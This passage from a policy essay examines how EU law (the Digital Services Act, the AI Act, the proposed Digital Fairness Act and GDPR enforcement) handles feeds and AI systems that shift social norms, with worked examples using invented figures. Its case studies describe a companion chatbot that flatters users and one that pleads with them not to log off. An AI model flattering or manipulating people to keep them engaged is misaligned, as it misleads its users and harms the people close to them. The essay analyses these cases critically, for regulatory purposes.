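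On 6 November 2026, the Commission applied these duties to a ranking system, provisionally finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows someone one video after another about sadness or body image. The series can be harmful even when each video is harmless and within the platform's rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) identifies gaps in TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos, but the report does not state how much repetition the company tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". As evidence, TikTok counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules, although the safeguard concerns videos that break none. It also counted how many people used its optional tools, which does not show whether the tools helped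 them.

TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, companies will have to examine the combined effect of a series of recommendations, which is how a feed influences norms. That decision would still not set a limit on how many sad videos a feed can show.

### The AI Act's assessments and code of practice

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Requiring organisations to consider groups improves on the GDPR, but the duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies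 that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

None of the three test cases would normally need an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as relying on biometric data, among the high-risk uses. A companion chatbot that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed words would not be. Even the voice-based chatbot would usually be exempt from the assessment, because a commercial companion is not a public service.

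The duty also does not apply yet. The EU amended the dates this year, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Article 27 and the other rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards and had published only one standard by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they have only given the EU more time.

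The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Unlike the DSA, the Act defines these risks, and its definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole".

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply. Providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and set measurable risk levels in advance. This is more demanding than anything in the DSA reports. But the code mainly covers strategic attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour, which doesn't describe a chatbot that agrees with everyone because users rate agreement highly. European Parliament Research adds that following the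 code, unlike following an official standard, does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

### A worked assessment for the companion chatbot

An assessment of norms would have to be more specific than any of these. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Rebrean, Malgieri and Wagner, 2026) offers a decision tree for the DSA that takes an assessor from a service's context, through its parts and the people involved, to its risks. The sketch below follows a similar order, using invented figures.

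The provider first chooses a norm to measure. "Relationships" is too broad, so it chooses the rule that whoever shouted in a quarrel apologises first. Following Bicchieri, it asks participants how many out of ten people they know would apologise first after shouting, and how many think one should. It also asks whether participants apologised first after their own last quarrel, because expectations and behaviour can change separately.

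The affected group is users and the people close to them. The provider can't survey partners who don't know about the chatbot, so it recruits couples who both agree to take part. This leaves out people who use the chatbot secretly, whose partners may be the most affected. A separate survey of people who don't use companion chatbots could show whether the norm is changing more widely.

The provider asks its questions before each user's first chat to get a baseline. It then randomly gives half of the new users the usual chatbot and the other half a version trained to flatter less. Without this comparison, it could not distinguish the chatbot's effect from that of a bad winter or a popular television series. To have a good chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups whose answers have a standard deviation *s*, a study needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people in each group. If *s* is 2 and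 the provider wants to detect a difference of 0.3 out of ten, it needs about 710 people per group. If a third drop out, it has to recruit about 1,070 per group.

Suppose that the answers to the second question, on how many people think one should apologise, come out like this:

| Version | Before the first chat | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chatbot | 7.0 out of 10 | 6.4 |
| Less flattering chatbot | 7.0 out of 10 | 6.9 |

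The usual version lowered the expectation by 0.5 people in ten more than the other version did, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The provider must now decide whether this difference is large enough to require action, and there is no agreed measure for deciding that.

Statistics cannot determine the threshold. The figure of 0.3 is only the smallest shift that a study of this size can detect, and with 100,000 people in each group the provider could detect a shift of 0.03. The norm may have a tipping point, for example if people stop apologising once they think that fewer than six in ten would approve. But nobody knows where that point is, and it probably differs between couples. The average may also hide opposite effects, because someone who always apologised to a bullying partner may be better off expecting to do so less.

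The provider could ask participating users and their partners whether their relationship has become better or worse. This fits the idea that a change is harmful if it leaves people worse off by their own standards. The partners' answers would also provide a check when the chatbot has changed a user's standards. If a user is happier but the partner is not, someone still has to decide whose answer counts for more.

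A law could at least require the provider to publish its threshold, with reasons, before it sees the results. The provider might commit to act if the difference exceeds 0.3, or if more than a tenth of partners report that things have become worse. An authority could reject a threshold that was too lax, and the provider could not later excuse a difference of 0.5 by calling it "medium". The threshold would still be a judgment, but the public could see who had made it and argue about it.

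In this example the provider has to act. It could make the less flattering version the default, or have the chatbot describe the quarrel from the partner's side before taking a position. It would then have to repeat the survey, because counting the people who saw the partner's side would not show whether their expectations had recovered. If the difference stayed above the threshold, the provider would consult the authority, as under Article 36.

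If only one provider did all this, it might lose its users to rivals, which could easily offer the flattering replies that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred. The duty would therefore have to cover every provider, including start-ups that could not recruit 1,070 people per group. These start-ups could share a study or rely on one by the company that supplies their model.

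## Banned designs, default settings and who decides which influence is wrong

A ban on a particular design would spare those start-ups the survey. If a law forbids fake countdown clocks, an inspector can check a shop's website for one. Nobody has to measure expectations, and the ban applies whether or not the shop processes personal data. EU law already contains two bans on manipulation that don't depend on personal data, although legislators worded both much more loosely than a ban on countdown clocks. The European Commission proposed more bans in November 2026.

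### The bans already in force

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include making one option more prominent than another, repeating a question the user has already answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission found that X's blue checkmark breached this article. Anyone could buy the mark, but users might think it meant X had verified the account. The case is somewhat relevant to social norms because people use such marks to judge whose opinion counts.

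The article has large gaps. It applies only to services that store users' content and spread it to the public, so a writing assistant and a private chat with an AI companion fall outside it. It also exempts practices covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law on how businesses treat consumers. The article does apply to engagement-ranked feeds, but a feed that openly puts popular posts first may not deceive anyone in the legal sense. If a reader mistakes ten busy accounts for a majority, a regulator would still have to explain which decision the interface had impaired.

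Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers all kinds of AI system, including an assistant that runs on the writer's laptop. Point (a) bans manipulation, but an authority must establish every element in the table's first column. The other columns show how those elements apply to two of the test cases.

| Element | Slanted writing assistant | Flattering companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
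| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Plausible if the provider chose the slant and hid it, doubtful if it came from the training text | Doubtful, unless the provider trained the chatbot to flatter people so that they would stay |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's or group's ability to make an informed decision | Essays leaned towards the assistant's side, and most writers thought the suggestions balanced | People felt more in the right and less willing to apologise |
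| They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Perhaps the position they argue for | Perhaps a refusal to apologise, or a separation |
| This causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to | Hard to identify | Possible, but hard to trace to the chatbot |

The last element includes harm to "another person", so harm to a chatbot user's partner counts too. According to the Act's preamble, harm may also build up over time, and the provider need not have intended it. But the harm must be significant, which probably excludes most influence on norms. If people in a town became slightly ruder, the town would be worse off, but few judges would say that anyone in particular had suffered significant harm.

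Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique. The preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a specific situation. Loneliness after a divorce does not obviously fit, although a companion chatbot may have most influence then.

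### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, members had asked for legislation against addictive design in a December 2023 resolution. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, starting 12 months after it enters into force. As of December 2026, neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it.

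Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every business with an online interface, which closes the gap left by the exemptions. The makers of writing assistants and companion chatbots would therefore have to comply.

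An annex blacklists ten designs, which would be illegal in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The list also includes fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add designs without new legislation, by *delegated act*. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and the blog predicts an argument about whether a new ban is an essential element. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to add designs and would extend it to offline practices. Article 29 would also ban conduct that undermines these rules, such as a new design that has the same effect as a blacklisted one.

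Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission in its public consultation that existing law already deals with these harms. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* grants this argument only "surface appeal". The companies are partly right, since consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, as Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). But regulators have had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time, and the designs have spread regardless. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a study that the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one deceptive design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. A blacklist has the advantage of banning a design without anyone having to argue about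 its effect.

One part of the proposal deals with something very like a social norm. It would ban companies from giving misleading information about how popular a product is, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The supermarket sign claiming that most families in the neighbourhood have switched to oat milk would be illegal if it were false, though such a false sign is probably illegal already. Consumer law therefore protects people's empirical expectations, at least about what others buy. It protects them less when a feed gives a false impression without making a claim, as when a few hostile users write most of the posts.

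The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also limits the new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers. Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision even if the user pays nothing, so a chatbot that manipulated its user into staying could break the law. A writing assistant that changed someone's opinion on school testing probably would not, because it would have affected neither a purchase nor the time spent with the product.

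The DFA would treat vulnerability more broadly than either the AI Act or the old directive, which listed "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice targets vulnerable people, an authority judges its fairness from their point of view instead of an average consumer's. Article 5(3) would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, arguing that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness may change how anybody responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour. A user who tells a chatbot about a divorce might meet the new test, but someone who is merely bored and alone probably would not, and companion chatbots presumably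 have many more users of the second kind.

### The off switch in Article 17

Article 17 concerns addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this term had not appeared in the operative part of any EU legislative text until this autumn. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and certain interactions with AI, which could presumably include a companion chatbot pleading with its user not to log off. The rule would cover features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, and features that it could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it.

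For adults, Article 17 largely requires an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience of consumers. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defended the decision as proportionate. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said. She also said that capturing attention is part of companies' business plans and that many consumers want these features.

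Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact about business plans. They argue that when a company earns its money from engagement, designs that undermine users' autonomy are a predictable result. Their brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, would also add unacceptable addictive designs to the blacklist. The milder proposal in EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) is to presume a design unfair if it profiles people's emotions or removes cues that help them stop, such as the end of a page. Features that increase the time or money people spend would be off by default.

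Some members of the European Parliament agree. The Social Democrats want non-personalised feeds to be the default and addictive features to require the user's explicit consent. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the off switch a "historic mistake". The Christian Democrat Liesbet Sommen asked why adults should not get the protection that the Commission proposed for children in September in a separate bill, the KIDS Act.

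Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects that the off switch would repeat the history of the cookie banner. Companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and people's annoyance with it then became an argument for weakening data protection. She expects a new set of confusing settings to have the same effect. She also worries that companies could defend a manipulative feature as fair because users could have turned it off.

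The comparison with cookies is apt, but it counts against her own preference. The law already requires tracking cookies to be off by default, which is why people see so many banners. If endless scrolling were off by default, every app that profits from it would have a reason to keep asking users to turn it on.

Turning a feature off by default may help little if the app can keep asking users to turn it on. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 users want endless scrolling and 400 don't. If the feature is on by default and a tenth of the unwilling users find the off switch, 360 people still have a feature they don't want. Now suppose that it is off by default and the app asks everyone to turn it on. If 80% of those who want it agree, 120 go without it. If half of the unwilling users give in after repeated pop-ups, another 200 have the wrong setting, for a total of 320, only slightly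 fewer than before. If the law banned repeated pop-ups and only a tenth of the unwilling users gave in, the total would fall to 160.

Default-off is therefore much more effective when combined with the blacklist's ban on nagging than by itself. The example also shows that the choice of default is not symmetrical, because a company has a reason to help people turn a profitable feature on but no reason to help them turn it off.

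Those who would leave the choice to users still have reasonable arguments. People enjoy these features, and someone who is ill in bed may be glad of a programme that starts automatically. Among the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in, but this figure excludes those who opposed action, and people who answer a Commission consultation are not typical users. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The Commission's own researchers are also cautious, and the summary of the Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026) refers to "potential problematic uses" that might result from such designs.

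ITIF is right that the evidence doesn't fully support the word "addictive". But a legislator would only need to show that people regularly stay longer than they intended and would have preferred to stop, not that they are addicted. Researchers can find this out by asking people before and after use. This standard would not cover most novels, and the few it did cover don't change in response to each reader's behavior.

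A default setting affects social norms in a way that an individual switch does not, because it influences what people can expect of one another, including those who never open the settings. On some apps, two friends share a streak and must both send a message every day to keep it going. A teenager who turns off the counter may still offend a friend who has kept the streak going for 200 days. If streaks were off by default, a day without a message would mean nothing unless both friends had turned them on.

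Even so, Article 17 would not cover much of the influence that the experiments found. Without endless scrolling, readers of the imaginary platform with ten hostile users might see 40 posts a day instead of 80, but 53% of them would still be hostile. The Commission's consultation, as Osborne Clarke mentions, raised the more relevant possibility of letting users choose the criteria a service uses to recommend things to them. The writing assistant's slant is not a matter of compulsive use either. The chatbot's flattery might be, but few users would choose a "less agreement" setting, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering replies.

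### Who may call a norm worse

A data protection authority rarely has to judge how people should live. It can apply the same rules to a monk's records and a gambler's without deciding whether either lives well. Data protection is not perfectly neutral, since it favours individual autonomy and gives extra protection to children, but it leaves most decisions about how to live to individuals.

A law against bad changes in norms could not so easily avoid deciding which changes are bad. Suppose a feed shows its users many fathers who have taken six months of parental leave, and men in a small town begin to think their colleagues expect them to do the same. Some residents will call this progress, while others will call it pressure on families who would rather arrange things differently. Both groups can describe the change accurately and still disagree about whether the law should intervene.

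Legislators have three broad ways to answer. They can regulate how a system influences people, whatever the direction of that influence. They can name certain interests, such as health and equality, and act when a system damages them. Or they can decide which values the system should promote.

### Rules on how influence works

A law of the first kind would forbid deception, make a system easy to leave, and ensure that people get information from more than one source. The feed could show any number of fathers on leave, provided they were real and it did not falsely present them as a majority. The same rule would apply to a feed full of mothers who had given up work. This protects freedom of thought well, because no official has to approve of the resulting opinion.

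It is also the best answer to the majority's veto. Residents who dislike seeing same-sex couples hold hands could complain if a platform invented the couples, but not merely because real couples had become visible.

But process rules are less neutral than they look. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of worthwhile options and independence from manipulation. A law that guarantees multiple sources promotes this ideal, so a strict religious community that wants its members to hear one message has reason to object. Someone must also decide what counts as an undistorted picture of other people. A feed could give equal space to each person, each post or each political party, and the results would be very different.

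The other weakness of a law confined to process is that it does not cover honest influence. A companion chatbot might disclose its flattery, let users leave with one click, and never discourage them from seeing friends. The chatbot would comply with the law even if its flattery led users to stop apologising to their partners.

In the United States, even process rules may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if they interfere with how a platform orders posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could remove posts or reduce their reach. The majority reasoned that a platform that compiles and orders other people's posts by its own standards engages in expression, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not change the mix to achieve a better ideological balance. The Court sent both cases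 back to lower courts and left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior, which roughly describes one ranked purely for engagement.

A default can also raise a constitutional problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Anyone could get the material by opting in, but the Court thought people would hesitate to ask the government for something it had officially condemned. A rule that switched off autoplay would be much safer, because it applies to films regardless of their subject and nobody has to ask an official. A rule that switched off "divisive political content" would look more like the law in *Lamont*.

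### A list of protected interests

The Digital Services Act takes the second approach with its list of systemic risks, and the AI Act's ban does so more narrowly by requiring significant harm. This approach can deal with honest influence. If a feed persuades many teenagers that hardly anyone eats lunch, an authority can act on the medical consequences without having to define good taste or good company.

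People can dispute which interests belong on the list, but the choice is not arbitrary. An elected legislature chose them, most also appear in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and courts can review how an authority applies them. Because the list includes equality, growing acceptance of same-sex couples cannot count as damage, however many residents dislike it. That seems the right result, but it would be dishonest to present the list as neutral.

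Vague entries on the list are more dangerous. "Mental well-being" could cover almost any disagreeable experience, and a government could describe hostile reporting as a threat to "civic discourse". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) that freedom of expression protects ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Under the Charter, a limit on this freedom must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. A platform can rely on these tests in court, but a cautious company may remove lawful posts long before anyone sues.

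Interests can also conflict. To protect children's sleep, parents' groups may want a feed that makes late-night messaging seem odd, while a teenager isolated at home may depend on friends who are awake at midnight. A list of interests does not rank them, so whoever applies the list has to decide which matters more.

American courts have been more open to laws that protect minors, within limits. California restricts what it calls addictive feeds for minors whose parents have not consented. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of this law stand for the time being, partly because the industry's trade association had not shown that such feeds generally express the platforms' own views. The court blocked a provision that hid like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content. A state that hid like counts to weaken a feed's influence on norms could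 therefore lose in court. The law on chatbots is less settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Prescribed values

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, specify which values providers must promote. Article 6 requires providers to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for optimistic and supportive content. Article 11 requires them to show information that fits mainstream values in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists.

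The same rules also include consumer protections that would be familiar in Europe. Article 8 bars providers from using models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 17 requires them to offer either recommendations that do not rely on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users delete the labels the algorithm uses to describe them. China had this opt-out before the EU's Digital Services Act became law. A legal right to opt out of recommendations can evidently coexist with extensive state control over what people see.

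In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would have barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to end a conversation. It would also have banned services that damage people's relationships and required training data to reflect "core socialist values".

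The draft's clause on relationships addresses the couple with the chatbot more directly than any European rule does, but it would be hard to apply consistently. A chatbot that encouraged a woman to leave a violent husband would damage a relationship, and whether the authority thought this was wrong would depend on the official's view of marriage. A provider that feared the official's judgment would train its chatbot to recommend patience.

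Prescribed values fail the tests of free thought and expression almost by definition, and a law like Article 6 would not survive a legal challenge in the United States. Pluralistic ignorance is another problem, which should trouble even someone who shares the prescribed values. When the state requires every trending list to display approval, people lose the means to discover that their neighbours have doubts too. The authorities may also miss those doubts, since the feed they consult shows what they ordered it to show.

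### Designers choose too

Even if the law left influence on norms alone, as a libertarian might conclude from all this that it should, somebody would still have to decide the order in which a feed shows its posts. Ranking by clicks gives weight to whatever makes people click, and ranking by time gives weight to whoever posts most, even if the engineer who chose the ranking never thought about norms.

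De Gregorio (2023), in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the choice may belong to nobody. On this account, systems that learn from experience develop their own standards, for instance about which posts count as hate speech, and these escape both private and public oversight. De Gregorio calls this the "rule of tech". He uses "norm" more loosely than Bicchieri, since a threshold inside a filter is not something people expect of one another. His point still applies to the chatbot whose developers rewarded it for high ratings and unintentionally made it flatter users. Refusing to regulate that chatbot would protect its developers' freedom even though they never chose the flattery.

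A state and a company still differ. A user can leave a platform, though they may lose contacts, but can't opt out of the criminal law. Companies also differ from one another, while a rule on ranking would push all feeds in the same direction. On the other hand, voters can remove a government that chose badly, and a company's users have no vote. These differences favour rules that limit what designers may do over rules that prescribe results.

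A legislature could, for example, require large platforms to offer a feed that shows each author at most one post a day. On the imaginary platform, this would reduce the hostile share of what people see from 53% to the true figure of 10%. No official would have to decide what hostility is, and a platform on which most people really were hostile would still look that way. One drawback is that a newspaper with forty stories would get the same space as a person with one opinion, so legislators would have to decide whether a newspaper counts as one author. The feed would have a much larger effect as the default, because as an option alongside the usual ranking it would correct the picture only for people who chose it.

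An American court might well strike down a compulsory version. The *Moody* majority rejected the aim of correcting the mix of speech that people encounter, which would be the rule's whole purpose. European judges have been more willing to accept pluralism as a reason for regulation, at least in broadcasting. In *NIT v Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the withdrawal of a television channel's licence after repeated one-sided news coverage. The channel had favoured the opposition, so the case also shows how a balance rule can help a government against its critics. A cap on posts per author would be harder to abuse in this way, because anyone can check it by counting the posts.

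## Enforcement: who can act, what must be proved and what the law changed

Although anyone can count posts, a cap on them has little effect unless someone has the right to bring a case against a platform that breaks it and an authority decides the case in reasonable time. The GDPR leaves most enforcement to national data protection authorities, whose record since 2018 gives some idea of how a law on norm-shaping systems would work in practice.

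### Five years of a cookie banner

In August 2021 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an individual about the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. Article 80(1) lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them. Article 77 allows complaints in the country where a person lives or works, but the authority in the country of the company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. The Austrian authority therefore had to pass the complaint to Belgium, which it did in June 2023 (EDPB, 2026).

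A lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. The Belgian authority's draft would have dismissed noyb's complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, without examining the banner. A Brussels court had recently quashed a decision in a very similar case because the authority had not found an abuse. The Austrian authority objected to the draft in September 2025, and the Belgian authority refused to change it. The dispute went to the EDPB, which can settle such disputes by a two-thirds majority.

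On 28 May 2026, nearly five years after the complaint, the EDPB found that nobody had demonstrated an abuse. It told the Belgian authority to examine the banner and submit a new draft. The authorities had not yet decided the merits of the complaint.

McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, written for businesses, explains why the Belgian authority was suspicious. noyb had used software to find faulty banners, then had its own staff visit the sites so that they would qualify as data subjects. The law firm fears that any campaign group can now do the same with thousands of complaints. That worry is fair where authorities lack staff, but whether a complainant went looking for a banner does not affect whether the banner is lawful.

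If the authority finds a breach, it can fine VRT, order it to change the banner, or both. VRT could then appeal to a national court, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice. noyb's client could also go to court if the authority dismissed the complaint or did nothing. Since February 2026, companies have also been able to challenge a binding EDPB decision directly before the EU courts, according to the National Law Review. WhatsApp brought such a challenge in 2021, and it took over four years to establish that the courts could hear it.

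### Damages and representative action

People can also sue a company for compensation under Article 82. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and a man who was offended by the party it matched him with claimed €1,000. The Court of Justice held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, and suggested about €100 for people whose details were scraped from Facebook.

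Few people will sue on their own over €100, so representation matters. Article 80(2) allows member states to let non-profit bodies act without anyone's mandate. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer association, the Court held that such a body need not identify an affected person or prove that a particular person's rights had been infringed. Article 80(2) does not cover compensation, so groups seeking it rely on the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions.

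### Fines, delays and budgets

Authorities imposed about €1.16 billion in fines in 2025, according to the country table in the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They differ in how they use this power, as the examples of five countries show.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
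| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €870 |

Ireland and France accounted for 88% of the value of fines in 2025. Nearly all of the Irish total was a single fine of €530 million on TikTok, mainly for sending users' data to China. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports that the Irish authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* (2026) puts the total for all authorities over that period at €7.1 billion. Companies have contested many of the largest fines in court.

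Most cases end without a fine. noyb calculates in *Data Protection Day* that only 1.3% of cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023, and in *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* it counts 62 fines and 3,813 complaints in Austria in 2024. A low rate does not prove that enforcement has failed, because some complaints are unfounded and an order may stop a breach without a fine.

Delay is harder to excuse. Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide, but noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* reports that a three-year wait for a decision on a cookie banner is not exceptional. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), more than 85% of its 800 or so cases were still undecided in 2023. Noyb files many complaints, so it is hardly neutral, but the VRT case fits its account.

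Limited funding is part of the problem. In 2022 the authorities' combined budgets totaled just over €330 million, less than the later fine on TikTok alone, and fines usually go to the state rather than the authority. The Austrian authority has since announced that budget cuts will force it to restrict its work. New cross-border cases rose from 350 in 2024 (according to Mondaq) to 414 in 2025.

### Deadlines from April 2027

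The EU's response is a regulation on cross-border cases, the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026, but Matheson notes that it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, and no purely domestic ones. A complaint will then go through these steps:

1. The authority that receives it checks a short list of required information. It has two weeks to reject an incomplete complaint and six weeks to send a complete one to the lead authority. In the VRT case this transfer took 22 months.
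2. The lead authority has six weeks to confirm that it is competent, and then three months to circulate a summary of the key issues, so that disagreements come out early.
3. It must submit a draft decision within 15 months of confirming its competence. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is complex. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months.
4. If no other authority objects within four weeks, it has one month to adopt the decision.

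At full length this takes about 20 months, or 32 with the extension. A dispute before the EDPB would add more.

The deadlines are less strict than they look, because a late decision is still valid. But a complainant can cite a missed deadline in court. If the lead authority also misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act may take provisional measures in its own country. The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint about individual rights once the company has complied, unless the complainant objects within four weeks. This suits a chatbot user who only wants a copy of their chats.

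Under the preamble, reporting a breach that does not concern one's own data does not count as a complaint. This matters more for social norms than any deadline, because a resident who has never used the feed, and about whom the platform holds no data, could write to the authority about the feed's effect on the town but would have no right to a decision.

### What changed online

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) analysed data from Adobe's analytics software on 1,084 online firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, the data cover both 2017 and 2018, which helps separate the law's effect from the usual seasonal changes. Recorded page views by EU users fell by 12%, as did recorded revenue.

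If a visitor refuses analytics cookies and buys a pair of shoes, the shop still makes the sale, but its analytics omit both the visit and the purchase. Goldberg and colleagues therefore split the recorded drop into a real part and a part due to missing records. An earlier version of their paper found small early reductions in visits and revenue from people who had clicked on an advert or a marketing email.

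In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used data from an intermediary that serves much of the online travel industry to compare changes where the GDPR applied with changes where it did not. After the law required an opt-in, the intermediary observed 12.5% fewer consumers but could track the remaining ones for longer (about 8%, according to MIT Sloan). Those consumers were also worth more to advertisers on average.

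This is probably because privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies. Someone who deleted them every evening would have looked like 30 different travellers in a month. Once such people could refuse tracking altogether, they disappeared from the data and everyone else became easier to predict. People who withheld their data thus exposed those who did not, whereas in the data markets that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, people who sell their data expose others who resemble them.

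The effects on markets look worse. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the entry of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so fewer attempts probably mean fewer successes. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the GDPR took effect, and the market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, the largest of which is Google.

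These studies measure effects on data collection and business, and there is little evidence on whether people gained control. The drop in visible travellers suggests that a fair number of people used the choice they were given. It does not show that websites respected their answer, and the 2024 study of 97,000 sites suggests that many do not. A research summary by the MSI (2023), a marketing research institute, found a great deal of work on the GDPR's unintended costs and very little on its benefits to consumers. Some of this imbalance arises because analytics software can count lost page views but not how many people felt free to look up a disease.

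### Rights as a continuing argument

In *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, the legal scholar Giulia Gentile accepts much of this criticism but defends enforcement based on rights. She answers three objections. The first, from Purtova and others, is that a law covering everything cannot be enforced. The second is that judges give data protection too much weight against other rights, such as freedom of expression, and export Europe's balance between those rights to the rest of the world. The third is that the GDPR's procedures, such as impact assessments, make companies look responsible without changing their business model.

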